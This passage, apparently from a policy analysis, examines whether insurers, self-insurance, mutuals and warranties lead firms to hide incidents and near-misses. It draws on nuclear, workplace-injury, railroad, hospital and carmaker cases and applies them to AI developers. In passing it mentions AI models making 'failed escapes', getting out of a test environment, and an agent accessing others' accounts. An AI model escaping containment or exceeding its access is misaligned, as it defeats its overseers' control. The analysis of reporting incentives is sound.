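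Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to forbid a final report. One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily, and one gave investigators the rule "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations, because if a client followed only three out of nine, a future plaintiff could use the other six against it.

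The insurers "virtually never" received anything written by the investigators either, and relied on phone calls, which one insurer compared to a game of telephone. A broker described lawyers who presented slides and would not let insurers photograph them. Insurers mostly accepted this, because a document shared with them might lose its legal protection, and they would have to pay for any lawsuit that resulted. Several interviewees thought that a more demanding insurer would also lose customers. Some lawyers also held back because the insurer might use the findings to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

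So a real company like Alder might send its letter but tell the insurer very little about why the event happened. The insurer then couldn't warn its other clients about the cause.

The study's interviews can't establish how common a practice is, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not compare insured companies with uninsured ones. Lawyers at expensive firms outside the insurers' lists were more willing to allow reports in some cases, but their clients probably differ in other ways too. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, adds data on the commercial relationships in the field, but it also relies on 69 interviews, apparently the same ones, so it is not independent confirmation.

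One lawyer made an exception, commissioning a full report only when the attackers had taken no personal information that the client would have to disclose and the event had affected nobody, because then no outsider would ever see the report. If others think the same way, companies may write up their near-misses more thoroughly than their incidents. That counts against the argument, drawn from Arlen, that investigating near-misses exposes a company most. But this is one lawyer's remark, and the lawyer allowed the report only because it would stay inside the company.

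One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and another insurer had drafted a policy requiring clients to hand over everything their investigators wrote. If such terms became standard, premise 1 would be much stronger.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Losing an insurer matters more if insurers prevent accidents as well as pay for them. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article condensed for the Cato Institute, argue that insurers can do some of a regulator's work, since government regulators on average have no better information and aren't paid by results. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* extends the idea to AI. An insurer that must pay the claims has more reason to judge a developer honestly than a certifier the developer hires.

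Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also worked on the interview study, are sceptical. Insurance weakens a client's reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do about safety merely limits this damage. A deductible, for instance, makes a firm more careful only by leaving part of its loss uninsured. Insurers also have little reason to spend money making a client safer when a competitor can then offer that client a lower price.

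Trout argues that insurance adds little, and may make things worse, if a firm already takes proper care because it pays for its accidents. But a good insurer can push a firm to take more care than it would uninsured if the firm could never pay for its worst accident, or is skimping on safety to beat its rivals.

The evidence Trout collects on pollution roughly fits this. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance for rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, reduced the harm. So a developer that drops its cover for everyday product failures probably loses little in safety. Losing cover for catastrophes would matter more, but developers can hardly buy it anyway.

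The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers specialising in one industry can reduce losses. Trout accepts that a liability insurer can reduce its payouts by helping to hide evidence, and he considers this the worst way the system can fail. Strict liability would weaken this incentive, because a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less use for evidence of it.

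### Captives and mutuals

Trout lists lighter information-sharing duties as one attraction of captive insurers. For near-misses, having a captive is hardly different from having no insurer, and premise 2 holds.

Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a financial reason to warn the others about a fault. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and the same fault has a 3% chance of causing a $500 million loss at each. A developer that repairs its own system and tells nobody still expects to pay a fifth of the other four's expected losses (4 × 3% × $500 million), or $12 million. Outside a mutual, it would pay nothing for their losses and might gain their customers.

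Competitors can insure one another, as large American law firms do through their mutuals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites this example in support of a proposal to make AI developers share liability for one another's disasters, in the hope that they would monitor each other and perhaps form a mutual of their own. Trout describes a discouraging precedent. Since 1975, American law has required every reactor owner to contribute after a major accident at any plant, but the owners formed no mutual and did little effective policing of one another until they had a disaster.

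### How nuclear plants share their near-misses

That disaster followed a near-miss that too few people had heard about. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the fault in about twenty minutes. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators, who had received no warning, made the same mistake at almost full power, and about half the core melted.

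The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), in 1980. Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes, including ones that caused no harm. INPO's analysts pick out the events that could have been worse and write to all the plants about the causes and remedies. Inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, later check what each plant did in response. NEIL insures only INPO members, and according to Trout, INPO's inspection results now influence NEIL's premiums. A plant that ignored a warning about another plant's near-miss could therefore pay higher premiums.

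The industry and its regulator learn from the near-misses, but the public sees little about them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO's event reports, which INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence.

It is unclear how much credit insurance deserves. Three Mile Island already had an outside insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, when the accident happened. INPO is older than NEIL and relies mostly on peer pressure. The law also requires plants to report significant events to the regulator, which can take away their licences. INPO once leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the regulator, and the owner's chief executive lost his job. An insurer working without INPO and the regulator would have had less leverage over plant owners.

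### A mutual for AI developers

Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist wrote the September 2026 proposal for a mutual of frontier AI companies. They argue that courts are slow and ill-equipped to handle AI accidents, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts working out what went wrong. Members of the mutual would review one another's incidents, and the mutual would also enforce safety standards and pay for shared safety research.

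Trout had set out much of the design earlier. The mutual would be a non-profit, its premiums would depend on each member's risk and level of activity, and no single member would control the board. It would face few antitrust obstacles as long as it did not exclude competitors arbitrarily. Trout doubts that developers will form one unprompted. The 2025 paper therefore recommends a law requiring the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and barring them from using captive insurers to meet the requirement.

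Ordinary insurers would struggle to supply that much. Those Trout spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, but probably not much more than $500 million, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same amount of cyber cover at typical rates.

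All three authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune (2025) names Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and Dattani as founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has written a safety standard for AI agents and sells insurance for them. The company employs Trout but did not pay for the 2025 paper. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the company's work as developing standards, audits and risk models for insurers. A mutual would need all three. But the evidence that mutuals are good at preventing losses is much older than the company, and even sceptics accept part of it.

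For near-misses, the details of peer review would matter more than the insurance. If members had to report only events that led to claims, the mutual would learn no more than an ordinary insurer. If they also had to report failed escapes and blocked attacks, engineers from other developers could recognise close calls that an insurance company would miss. But those engineers would also learn what a competitor's model can do. The utilities that founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so admitting a mistake revealed little that a competitor could use. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a frank account of how a model got out of its test environment could help a rival considerably.

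## Evidence from self-insured employers, railways and hospitals

AI developers have not existed long enough to show whether companies that pay for their own accidents report them less. Some employers, railways and hospitals have paid for theirs for decades. If premise 3 is right, and such firms save money by not reporting an accident or by giving it a milder label, their records should show that they do so.

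Most of this evidence concerns injuries rather than near-misses, because governments rarely require anyone to count near-misses. Injuries are harder to hide than near-misses, since at least one person outside management knows about each injury. A firm that hides injuries would probably hide near-misses too, but a firm that reports every injury might still hide near-misses.

### Comparing self-insured and insured employers

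Under US workers' compensation, an employer pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of a worker hurt on the job, whoever was at fault, and the worker usually gives up the right to sue. Most employers buy insurance to cover these claims, but states let some self-insure, which means paying claims from their own funds. RAND's *Workers' Compensation Outcomes Differ Little at Self-Insured and Insured Firms* explains that self-insured firms are large employers that have shown the state they can bear the cost. They differ from a typical insured firm in size, often in industry and perhaps in how well they are run, so simply comparing the two groups' injury rates reveals little about the effect of insurance.

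Insured and self-insured employers often have the same legal duty to report injuries. The Missouri Department of Labor's *Self-insurance*, a help page for employers, says the injury-reporting requirements are the same for both. If self-insured firms in Missouri report less, different reporting rules are not the reason.

A workplace injury in the United States can lead to both a compensation claim and an entry in the injury log that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers for their logged cases, so researchers can look for claims that are missing from the employers' answers.

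*Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries* (Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto, 2016) compares 55,745 Washington State claims for lost working time, from 2003 to 2011, with the survey's records. Washington suits this test because the worker and a doctor file the claim, so the employer can't stop it. Nearly all employers there must buy insurance from a state fund, but about 400 of the largest insure themselves. The survey had captured 73% of the claims at state-insured employers and 67% of those at self-insured ones.

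The researchers think that gap of six percentage points came from their data, so it may not support premise 3. Suppose the survey covers a retailer's warehouse in Tacoma and a worker is hurt at its Seattle warehouse. If the claim doesn't show which warehouse, it can look like an injury that Tacoma failed to report. Most self-insured claims didn't record the site, while state-insured claims did. Among claims with no match in the survey, 18% of the self-insured ones could have belonged to several surveyed sites, against 1% of the state-insured ones.

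Their explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Sites with 1,000 or more employees reported 86% of claims, while sites with 11 to 49 employees reported 61%. Self-insured firms are large, so they might have been expected to report a larger share than the state fund's mostly small clients. Either the matching problem was severe enough to hide that advantage, or some self-insured firms did report less. The study can't show which, because its detailed statistical comparison of industries and sizes covered only state-insured employers.

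Within that group, large construction sites left out claims at about twice the rate of large factories. They all had the same outside insurer. Other researchers have blamed construction bidding, where a contractor with a high injury rate can lose work. Wuellner and her colleagues point out that bidding can't explain the missing claims in schools or shops.

Workers' compensation claims also undercount injuries. *Sociodemographic, Industry and Health Factors Associated With Underutilization of Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Wuellner and Bonauto, 2025) used telephone surveys of 31,171 Washington workers. Of those who had needed treatment for a work injury or illness in the past year, only 51.3% said workers' compensation had paid for it. Roughly half of these injuries and illnesses therefore never reached the records that researchers use to detect underreporting by employers.

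Some comparisons are evidence against premise 3. *The Relative Burden of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses in Firefighters*, which covers Washington claims from 2006 to 2020, reports higher rates of lost-time claims at self-insured employers than at state-insured ones for firefighters, police and all other workers. Self-insured fire departments are larger and may answer different kinds of calls, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-insurance either.

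The closest to a like-for-like comparison comes from Australia. *Comparison of Return to Work Practices and Outcomes* (Collie, Lane and colleagues, 2018) covered about 730,000 claims, all from large employers in industries where self-insurance is common. Self-insured employers decided claims faster. In interviews with 4,161 injured workers, those at self-insured firms felt more supported in making a claim, though not during the rest of the process. This doesn't fit well with the idea that self-insured firms frighten workers into silence. But the researchers could not match individual employers, and the survey probably missed workers who were too afraid to claim.

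### Counting deaths, which are hard to hide

Self-insured firms may report fewer injuries because they are safer or because they leave more injuries unreported. Asfaw and Pana-Cryan (2010) had found lower rates of non-fatal injury in American states where self-insured firms paid a larger share of benefits. To test which explanation was right, they studied deaths in *The Impact of Self-insuring for Workers' Compensation on Worker Fatality Rates*, because deaths are much harder to conceal than injuries. Self-insurance should reduce deaths if it leads firms to spend more on safety, but not if it only discourages reporting.

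In data covering almost all states from 1999 to 2005, a rise of ten percentage points in the self-insured share was associated with a 4.5% lower workplace death rate. The later abstract, *Self-insuring for workers' compensation benefits and occupational fatalities*, gives the same figure after controls for firm size, workforce make-up and industry mix.

The result fits Shavell's prediction that a firm liable for its own accidents takes more care, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared states, so they did not observe whether the self-insured firms were the ones with fewer deaths. Their 2010 model also estimates that, other things equal, states that ban private insurers have a death rate about two and a half times that of other states. The ban itself is very unlikely to cause so many deaths. Those states included Wyoming and North Dakota, where many people do dangerous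 work such as mining, drilling and farming, so the estimate probably reflects differences between states that the researchers had not measured. The self-insurance figure could contain some of the same error.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that self-insured firms report honestly. A firm can spend money on machine guards and also persuade a worker with a sore back not to file a claim. This is the combination of better repairs and fewer reports predicted in the earlier sections.

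### Texas firms that left workers' compensation

A firm that changes its arrangements in only one place offers a better comparison, because its size, industry and management stay the same. Texas is the only state where nearly any private employer may leave workers' compensation altogether. An employer that leaves loses its protection from negligence lawsuits by injured workers. Most large employers that leave set up their own injury plans.

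Morantz (2016), in *Rejecting the Grand Bargain*, used claims data from 15 large companies that had opted out of Texas workers' compensation, nine of them retail chains, to compare their Texas sites with their sites elsewhere between 1998 and 2010. For ten of the companies, she could also compare Texas claims before and after the company opted out. Injury costs fell by about 44%, from 14 cents to 8 cents per hour worked. The total number of claims didn't fall significantly, but claims for lost wages fell by a third. Severe injuries with an obvious cause, such as amputations and fractures, fell by about 47%.

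An amputation is hard to overlook, so that fall might mean the sites became safer. Morantz allows that the companies may instead have rejected more claims. Their plans gave them many grounds to do so. All 15 could deny a claim if the worker had not reported the injury by the end of the shift or within 24 hours, although 13 made exceptions for good cause. The state system allows 30 days. Texas law also did not protect these workers from being fired for reporting an injury, which left them only a federal claim with weaker remedies.

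A larger study did not confirm the fall in severe injuries. In *Opting out of Workers' Compensation*, Jinks, Kniesner and colleagues (2019) followed 25 companies that left the Texas system between 2004 and 2016, with about 846,000 injury claims. They found no significant change in severe injuries or in the number of accepted claims with medical costs. Denied claims rose by about 165%, total spending fell by 46% and days of lost work fell by roughly 80%. They suggest that workers reported more possible injuries to avoid missing the one-day deadline, and that the companies denied many of the claims.

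Both studies hold size, industry and management steady, but neither isolates self-insurance. All 25 companies in the larger study paid their own claims both before and after they left the system. Leaving changed the deadline, the choice of doctor, the grounds for refusal and the right to sue. The extra denied claims therefore suggest that a reporting system's rules can change how much people report even when the same company pays throughout, though in Texas it was the injured workers who stood to lose by staying silent.

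Neither dataset covers near-misses or even minor injuries. Morantz's leaves out injuries that received only first aid, and Jinks and colleagues dropped incident reports that had not become claims. If the companies had started to call more injuries "first aid", neither study would have detected the change.

### Injuries filed as first aid

Under OSHA rules, an employer generally has to log an injury if the worker needs medical treatment beyond first aid, misses work or has to move to lighter duties. A bandage is first aid, but stitches are medical treatment. An employer that can influence how a nurse treats a cut can therefore influence whether the cut goes in the log. Reclassifying an injury this way may also change the care the worker receives.

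The temptation to underreport workplace injuries appears to be common. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed health professionals who treat injured workers. About a third said they had been pressured to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing a report. GAO also found that workers feared punishment, and that employers feared higher compensation costs and lost contracts. OSHA's audits were a weak check because inspectors looked at records two years after the event, when the workers involved had often left, according to ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks*.

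GAO had reviewed the accuracy of injury records two decades earlier, and about a quarter of the employers in two of the studies it examined had under-recorded injuries or illnesses. Neither review separated self-insured employers from insured ones. An insured employer whose premium follows its claims has the same reason to leave a cut out of its injury log, so the pressure GAO described isn't evidence about self-insurance in particular.

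In January 2016 OSHA cited Amazon for failing to record 26 work-related injuries and illnesses at its warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, which had its own first-aid clinic. The agency also warned that clinic staff were giving care beyond what their licences allowed, without a doctor's supervision. The proposed fine was $7,000, or about $270 for each missing entry, which is less than many employers would pay for one emergency room visit.

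OSHA did not say whether Amazon was self-insured in New Jersey at the time, and the violation would have been the same either way. The case shows that a large company left injuries out of a legally required log, but not that self-insurance was the reason.

### American railroads

Railroads come closer to the conditions in the argument. Their workers are not covered by workers' compensation. Under the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, an injured railroad worker has to show that the company's negligence played some part in the accident, and can then recover full damages, including for pain. The largest railroads pay nearly all such claims themselves and insure only the part of a loss above tens of millions of dollars. Accident reports can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If paying their own losses makes companies in any industry report less, it should do so at railroads.

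In 1989 GAO examined the 1987 records of five railroads and found that the railroads had left out some injuries and accidents and described others inaccurately. In 1996 the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's safety regulator, responded by requiring each railroad to adopt a written plan for checking its own reports, with a policy against intimidating employees who report injuries.

In 2005 the Transportation Department's inspector general examined serious collisions at road crossings, which railroads must report immediately by telephone to a national centre. The railroads had failed to phone in about 21% of them. The inspector general found this by comparing the calls with written reports the railroads filed later, so the railroads had not hidden the collisions altogether. But without prompt warning, investigators could not visit while the evidence was fresh.

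At a congressional hearing in 2007, railroad employees described supervisors who pressed them not to report injuries and disciplined those who did. In January 2013 BNSF, one of the largest railroads, signed an agreement with OSHA to end a policy of giving employees disciplinary points for being injured on the job, which had given them a good reason not to report injuries.

This evidence is consistent with premise 3 but doesn't test it, because no comparable group of large railroads buys full insurance. Managers may have discouraged reports because of the money at stake in lawsuits. They may also have done so because railroads judged supervisors by their injury counts, which a fully insured railroad could have done too.

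### Network Rail and its contractors

Network Rail owns and maintains most of Britain's railway track, and contractors do much of the work. In 2010, British law required employers to report major injuries, such as broken bones, and lesser injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days. That year, the rail regulator became suspicious because the number of lesser injuries looked too low compared with the number of major ones.

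The reasoning is similar to the American study's use of deaths. As an invented example, suppose similar companies report six lost-time injuries for every major one. If a contractor reports 20 major injuries but only 50 lost-time injuries, instead of the expected 120, either it has an unusual mix of accidents or about 70 injuries are missing from its reports.

Network Rail asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, for an independent review. The review, published in January 2011, estimated that Network Rail and its contractors had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years. Staff and contractors described pressure not to report accidents, and in some cases fear of what would happen if they did. Network Rail had set targets for accident rates and compared contractors by their results, and contractors believed they could lose work if their results were poor.

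The contractors kept injuries from the regulator and their client to protect their next contract, not because they paid for their own accidents. Most would have had an outside insurer, since British employers, apart from a few exempt bodies, must by law carry at least £5 million of insurance against claims by injured employees. That insurance doesn't cover the loss of a contract. Firms on the Washington construction sites had a similar motive and a similar reporting gap.

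The review isn't a controlled comparison. Its total is an estimate of events that nobody recorded properly, and the ratio method would also flag a company that had actually prevented minor injuries without preventing major ones. But the people who hadn't reported events gave consistent reasons, which the American railroad audits don't provide.

### Hospitals that told their patients

If silence always saved money, a hospital that paid for its own mistakes would be foolish to admit them. Two American hospitals tried it.

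The veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, changed its policy in 1987, after losing two malpractice cases that cost more than $1.5 million. When its staff found that a mistake had harmed a patient, the hospital told the patient or the family, even if they suspected nothing. It apologised, explained how to claim and offered a settlement. Steve Kraman and Ginny Hamm, who helped to run the policy, published the results in *Risk Management: Extreme Honesty May Be the Best Policy* (1999). From 1990 to 1996 the hospital faced 88 claims and paid about $1.3 million, or about $15,000 a claim. Compared with 35 similar veterans' hospitals, it had many claims but was in the lowest quarter for total payments.

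Lexington is an awkward example of a hospital bearing its own risk, however. The federal government doesn't buy malpractice insurance, and all but the smallest settlements come from the Treasury rather than the hospital's budget. Patients can't sue federal doctors personally or take their case to a jury. Being honest about errors was therefore unusually safe for the hospital's staff.

The University of Michigan Health System is a better test because its captive insurer covered its malpractice losses. Starting in 2001, the health system investigated complaints quickly, admitted mistakes, offered compensation when its care had fallen short, and otherwise defended itself. Michigan law helped by requiring patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which left time to talk.

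*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Allen Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) compares records from before and after the programme, covering 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the average monthly cost of liability fell by 59%.

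Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, and Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. Kachalia's 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals did have one. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the hospitals, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is more modest than Michigan's, but it shows that admitting mistakes need not be expensive.

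Self-insurance may even have made it easier for Michigan to apologise. Liability policies commonly forbid the client to admit fault or offer money without the insurer's consent, so a hospital with an outside insurer might have had to ask permission first, which can discourage disclosure. A hospital that owned its insurer could decide for itself.

The hospitals told patients about harm they had suffered, which is only part of what premise 3 covers. They did not publish their mistakes, and when a nurse caught a wrong dose before giving it, there was no injured patient to compensate. Their results are much stronger evidence about incidents than about near-misses.

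### What separates the cases

Arithmetic shows why a hospital might disclose a mistake and a railroad supervisor might not. Suppose, with invented figures, that telling a harmed patient about a mistake leads to a $150,000 settlement. If the hospital keeps quiet and the patient finds out anyway, the lawsuit costs $400,000, including lawyers' fees. If *q* is the chance that the patient finds out, silence costs an average of *q* × $400,000, which is less than $150,000 only if *q* is below 37.5%. A self-insured hospital that expects most patients to find out saves money by disclosing first.

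| Case | Who paid for losses | Could the victim sue? | Main pressure against reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State employers | A state fund or the employer | Usually not | Varied by industry | 73% of claims reported by insured firms, 67% by self-insured |
| Texas firms that opted out | The employer | Yes, but usually only in arbitration | Workers could be fired for reporting | Accepted claims unchanged, denied claims up about 165% |
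| American railroads | Mostly the railroad | Yes, for negligence | Discipline for injured workers | Missing, late and inaccurate reports |
| Network Rail and contractors | Outside insurers, for most contractors | Yes | Accident targets and fear of losing work | 500 to 600 injuries unreported |
| Lexington veterans' hospital | The Treasury | Yes, but with no jury | Little, once the policy began | Disclosed; low payments |
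| University of Michigan | The hospital's captive | Yes | Little, once the programme began | Disclosed; lawsuits down about 65% |

The value of *q* depends on who sees the event. In Washington, the worker's doctor files the claim, so an employer gains little by leaving the injury out of its own log, and self-insured employers did not clearly behave worse than insured ones. An on-site first-aid clinic lowers *q* because the only medical record then belongs to the employer.

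The right to sue makes being found out more expensive, so it favours honesty when discovery is likely. When discovery is unlikely, it favours silence, because telling someone who would never have known could bring a lawsuit. American railroads and the University of Michigan were both open to lawsuits and paid their own losses, but they behaved very differently.

Managers' incentives explain part of the difference. The supervisor who decides whether to write up an injury may be reviewed on the injury count and pay no part of a later $400,000 judgment. Michigan's leaders had assigned disclosure to the claims staff, who had no injury count to keep low. Network Rail's contractors needed a low count to win their next job.

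The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of premise 3, that not reporting saves money when outsiders are unlikely to find out or when someone's pay or next contract depends on low reported numbers. Both conditions can occur with or without outside insurance. None of the studies shows that self-insurance by itself reduces reporting, although the railroad evidence doesn't rule it out and the Washington figures leave a small possibility that it does.

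An AI near-miss usually has a low *q*, since the developer's logs are often the only trace of it. If a customer kept and read its own log of what the agent did, the developer would be in much the same position as a Washington employer whose injured worker has already seen a doctor.

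## Warranties and indemnities that settle failures privately

When a customer finds in its own logs that an AI agent under warranty has failed, it will usually tell the seller first, because the seller has promised to pay. Once paid, the customer has little reason to tell anyone else. A warranty can therefore keep outsiders from learning about a product's failures, even though it can also be good evidence that the product works.

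### How a warranty signals quality

Suppose two firms each sell an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a year, and each wrong refund costs the customer $2,000. The better agent gets 10 refunds wrong and the worse one gets 100. Promising to pay for mistakes would cost the better firm $20,000 a year and the worse firm $200,000. If buyers will pay $100,000 a year more for an agent that comes with the promise, only the better firm gains by promising. A buyer who can't test either agent can learn from the contracts which one is more reliable.

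The economist Michael Spence described how guarantees can signal quality in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). Sanford Grossman developed the idea in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about a seller who offers less than full cover, so even sellers of poor products offer full cover. The model assumes that buyers can't affect how often the product fails. An AI agent's customer often can, by choosing which files and accounts the agent may use, so a developer has good reason to exclude some failures from its warranty.

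The signal also covers only failures that cost the customer money. If the better refund agent accessed other people's accounts a thousand times a year and nobody lost anything, its warranty would still cost $20,000. So a generous warranty is evidence that few failures lead to payouts, but it is almost no evidence about near-misses.

A warranty helps the seller learn about small faults. A driver who would never sue over a loose door handle will take the car to a dealer if the repair is free. The maker may therefore have better records of the product's failures than any insurer. The car industry has decades of experience with what companies do with such records.

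### General Motors' "customer convenience" problem

In 2002 General Motors (GM) began making cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

Drivers had complained of stalling almost from the start. GM later hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety issue. According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, the company treated them as a matter of "customer convenience". The Center for Auto Safety (2014) quotes a passage from Valukas's findings explaining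 that GM staff reasoned a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road.

That label affected both reporting and repairs. A carmaker has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, about a safety defect, but no such deadline applies to an inconvenience. The label also led GM's committees to judge each possible repair by its cost, and they rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

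*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a February 2005 notice that GM sent to dealers but not to car owners. In it, GM asked dealers to advise customers to take unneeded items off their key rings. GM later offered a small plastic insert for the key to customers who complained, and its warranty records showed that 474 people received one. Each visit was a minor service matter that ended at the dealership.

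GM's reclassification of the defect was probably an honest mistake at first, because in 2004 and 2005 its engineers did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. By the spring of 2012, GM staff did know. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*), GM then waited about 20 months to tell NHTSA, while some of its staff deliberately kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process. Meanwhile, its dealers sold used cars with the faulty switch and certified them as safe. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and paid $900 million.

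An expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt found the cause in 2013 by taking two switches apart and comparing them. GM had not found it through its own warranty system. GM settled with the family that September for an undisclosed amount and recalled the cars the following February.

The case isn't a clean example of a company hiding what it knew to save money. At a House hearing, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, the subcommittee's chairman said Valukas had found incompetence and neglect but no sign of a cover-up. The criminal case, a year later, concerned only the last two years before the recall. The regulator also failed to use evidence it had. In 2007 GM sent it a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible cause of an airbag failure, but the two staff members who read it didn't note the link.

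### A law that counts repairs as well as recalls

Firestone, a tyre maker, also had the relevant data years before anyone acted on it. Customers had claimed compensation after the treads peeled off their tyres, often on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. Firestone did not use those claims to judge whether its tyres were safe. When Ford obtained the data in the summer of 2000, its analysts traced many of the claims within days to tyres from one factory in Decatur, Illinois. Firestone recalled millions of tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths in the United States.

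Two years earlier, Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, had noticed the pattern in 21 cases from the company's claims files. He emailed NHTSA about them in July 1998, but the agency did not follow up. This is a rare example of an outside insurer telling a regulator about a dangerous product. However, State Farm insured the drivers, not Firestone, so it had good reason to want the manufacturer to pay.

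Congress responded with the TREAD Act. The House Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) sets out the bill's reporting duties. Carmakers must report claims for deaths and serious injuries, totals of property-damage claims, and "customer satisfaction campaigns, consumer advisories, recalls, or other activity" involving repairs or replacements. That wording makes it harder for a carmaker to avoid a report by calling a recall something else, because the duty depends on whether the company repaired the cars. Carmakers also report how many vehicles they have made, so the regulator can calculate claim rates.

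The bill did not let the regulator demand records a company didn't have, so a firm that never investigated a fault had nothing more to hand over. It also restricted what the regulator could publish. NHTSA releases the death and injury reports but generally keeps the counts of warranty claims confidential.

### Honda's missing claims

A company can still leave incidents out of its reports. In December 2014 Honda signed NHTSA's *Consent Order* and agreed to pay two $35 million penalties, each the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. One was for failing to report deaths and injuries. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted 1,729 of these, so the penalty came to about $20,000 for each unreported incident.

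Honda blamed its staff's failure to enter dates in a database, software that miscoded some events, and its own misreading of the rule about which documents counted as notice of a claim. The consent order contains no finding that Honda acted deliberately.

The second penalty has more to do with warranties. Since reporting began in 2003, Honda had left some warranty claims out of its reports, including those for goodwill repairs, which a company pays for though its warranty doesn't require it. A carmaker may be most willing to make these repairs when a part has failed sooner than it should, and a regulator would particularly want to know about those cases, though an honest accountant might not count goodwill repairs as warranty claims.

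The penalties came years after the first suspicions. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, describes a carmaker that is evidently Honda. Two NHTSA employees telephoned the company in late 2011 or early 2012 about inconsistencies in its reports, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014.

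The same audit suggests that carmakers often used milder labels. NHTSA had the power to inspect their records but had never used it, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". NHTSA staff said some carmakers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". The rules sorted faults into 24 broad categories, while a typical vehicle has more than 15,000 components, so an airbag part inside a seat could count as a fault in the airbags, the seats or the electrical system. A carmaker could choose the least alarming of these without making a false report.

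Carmakers generally pay for warranty repairs themselves, so the audit is evidence that firms that bear such costs use milder labels when the label determines who reviews an event. The auditors didn't compare them with firms that have outside insurance, so the audit doesn't show that they do this more often.

### Tesla's goodwill agreements

Tesla also made goodwill repairs, and it asked some owners to sign an agreement first. In 2016 the owner of a Model S with suspension problems published the terms. Motor Authority reported that the owner had to keep the repair and the events behind it confidential, and promise not to "commence, participate or voluntarily aid in" any legal action against Tesla over them.

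NHTSA called the agreement "troublesome" and said no agreement should imply that owners must not contact the agency. Tesla replied that it would never ask a customer not to talk to a regulator. It said it wanted to ensure that it "doesn't do a good deed, only to have that used against us in court" (WGBH, 2016). Reuters' *Tesla to Clarify How Customers May Disclose Problems* (2016) reports that the company agreed to revise the wording within days.

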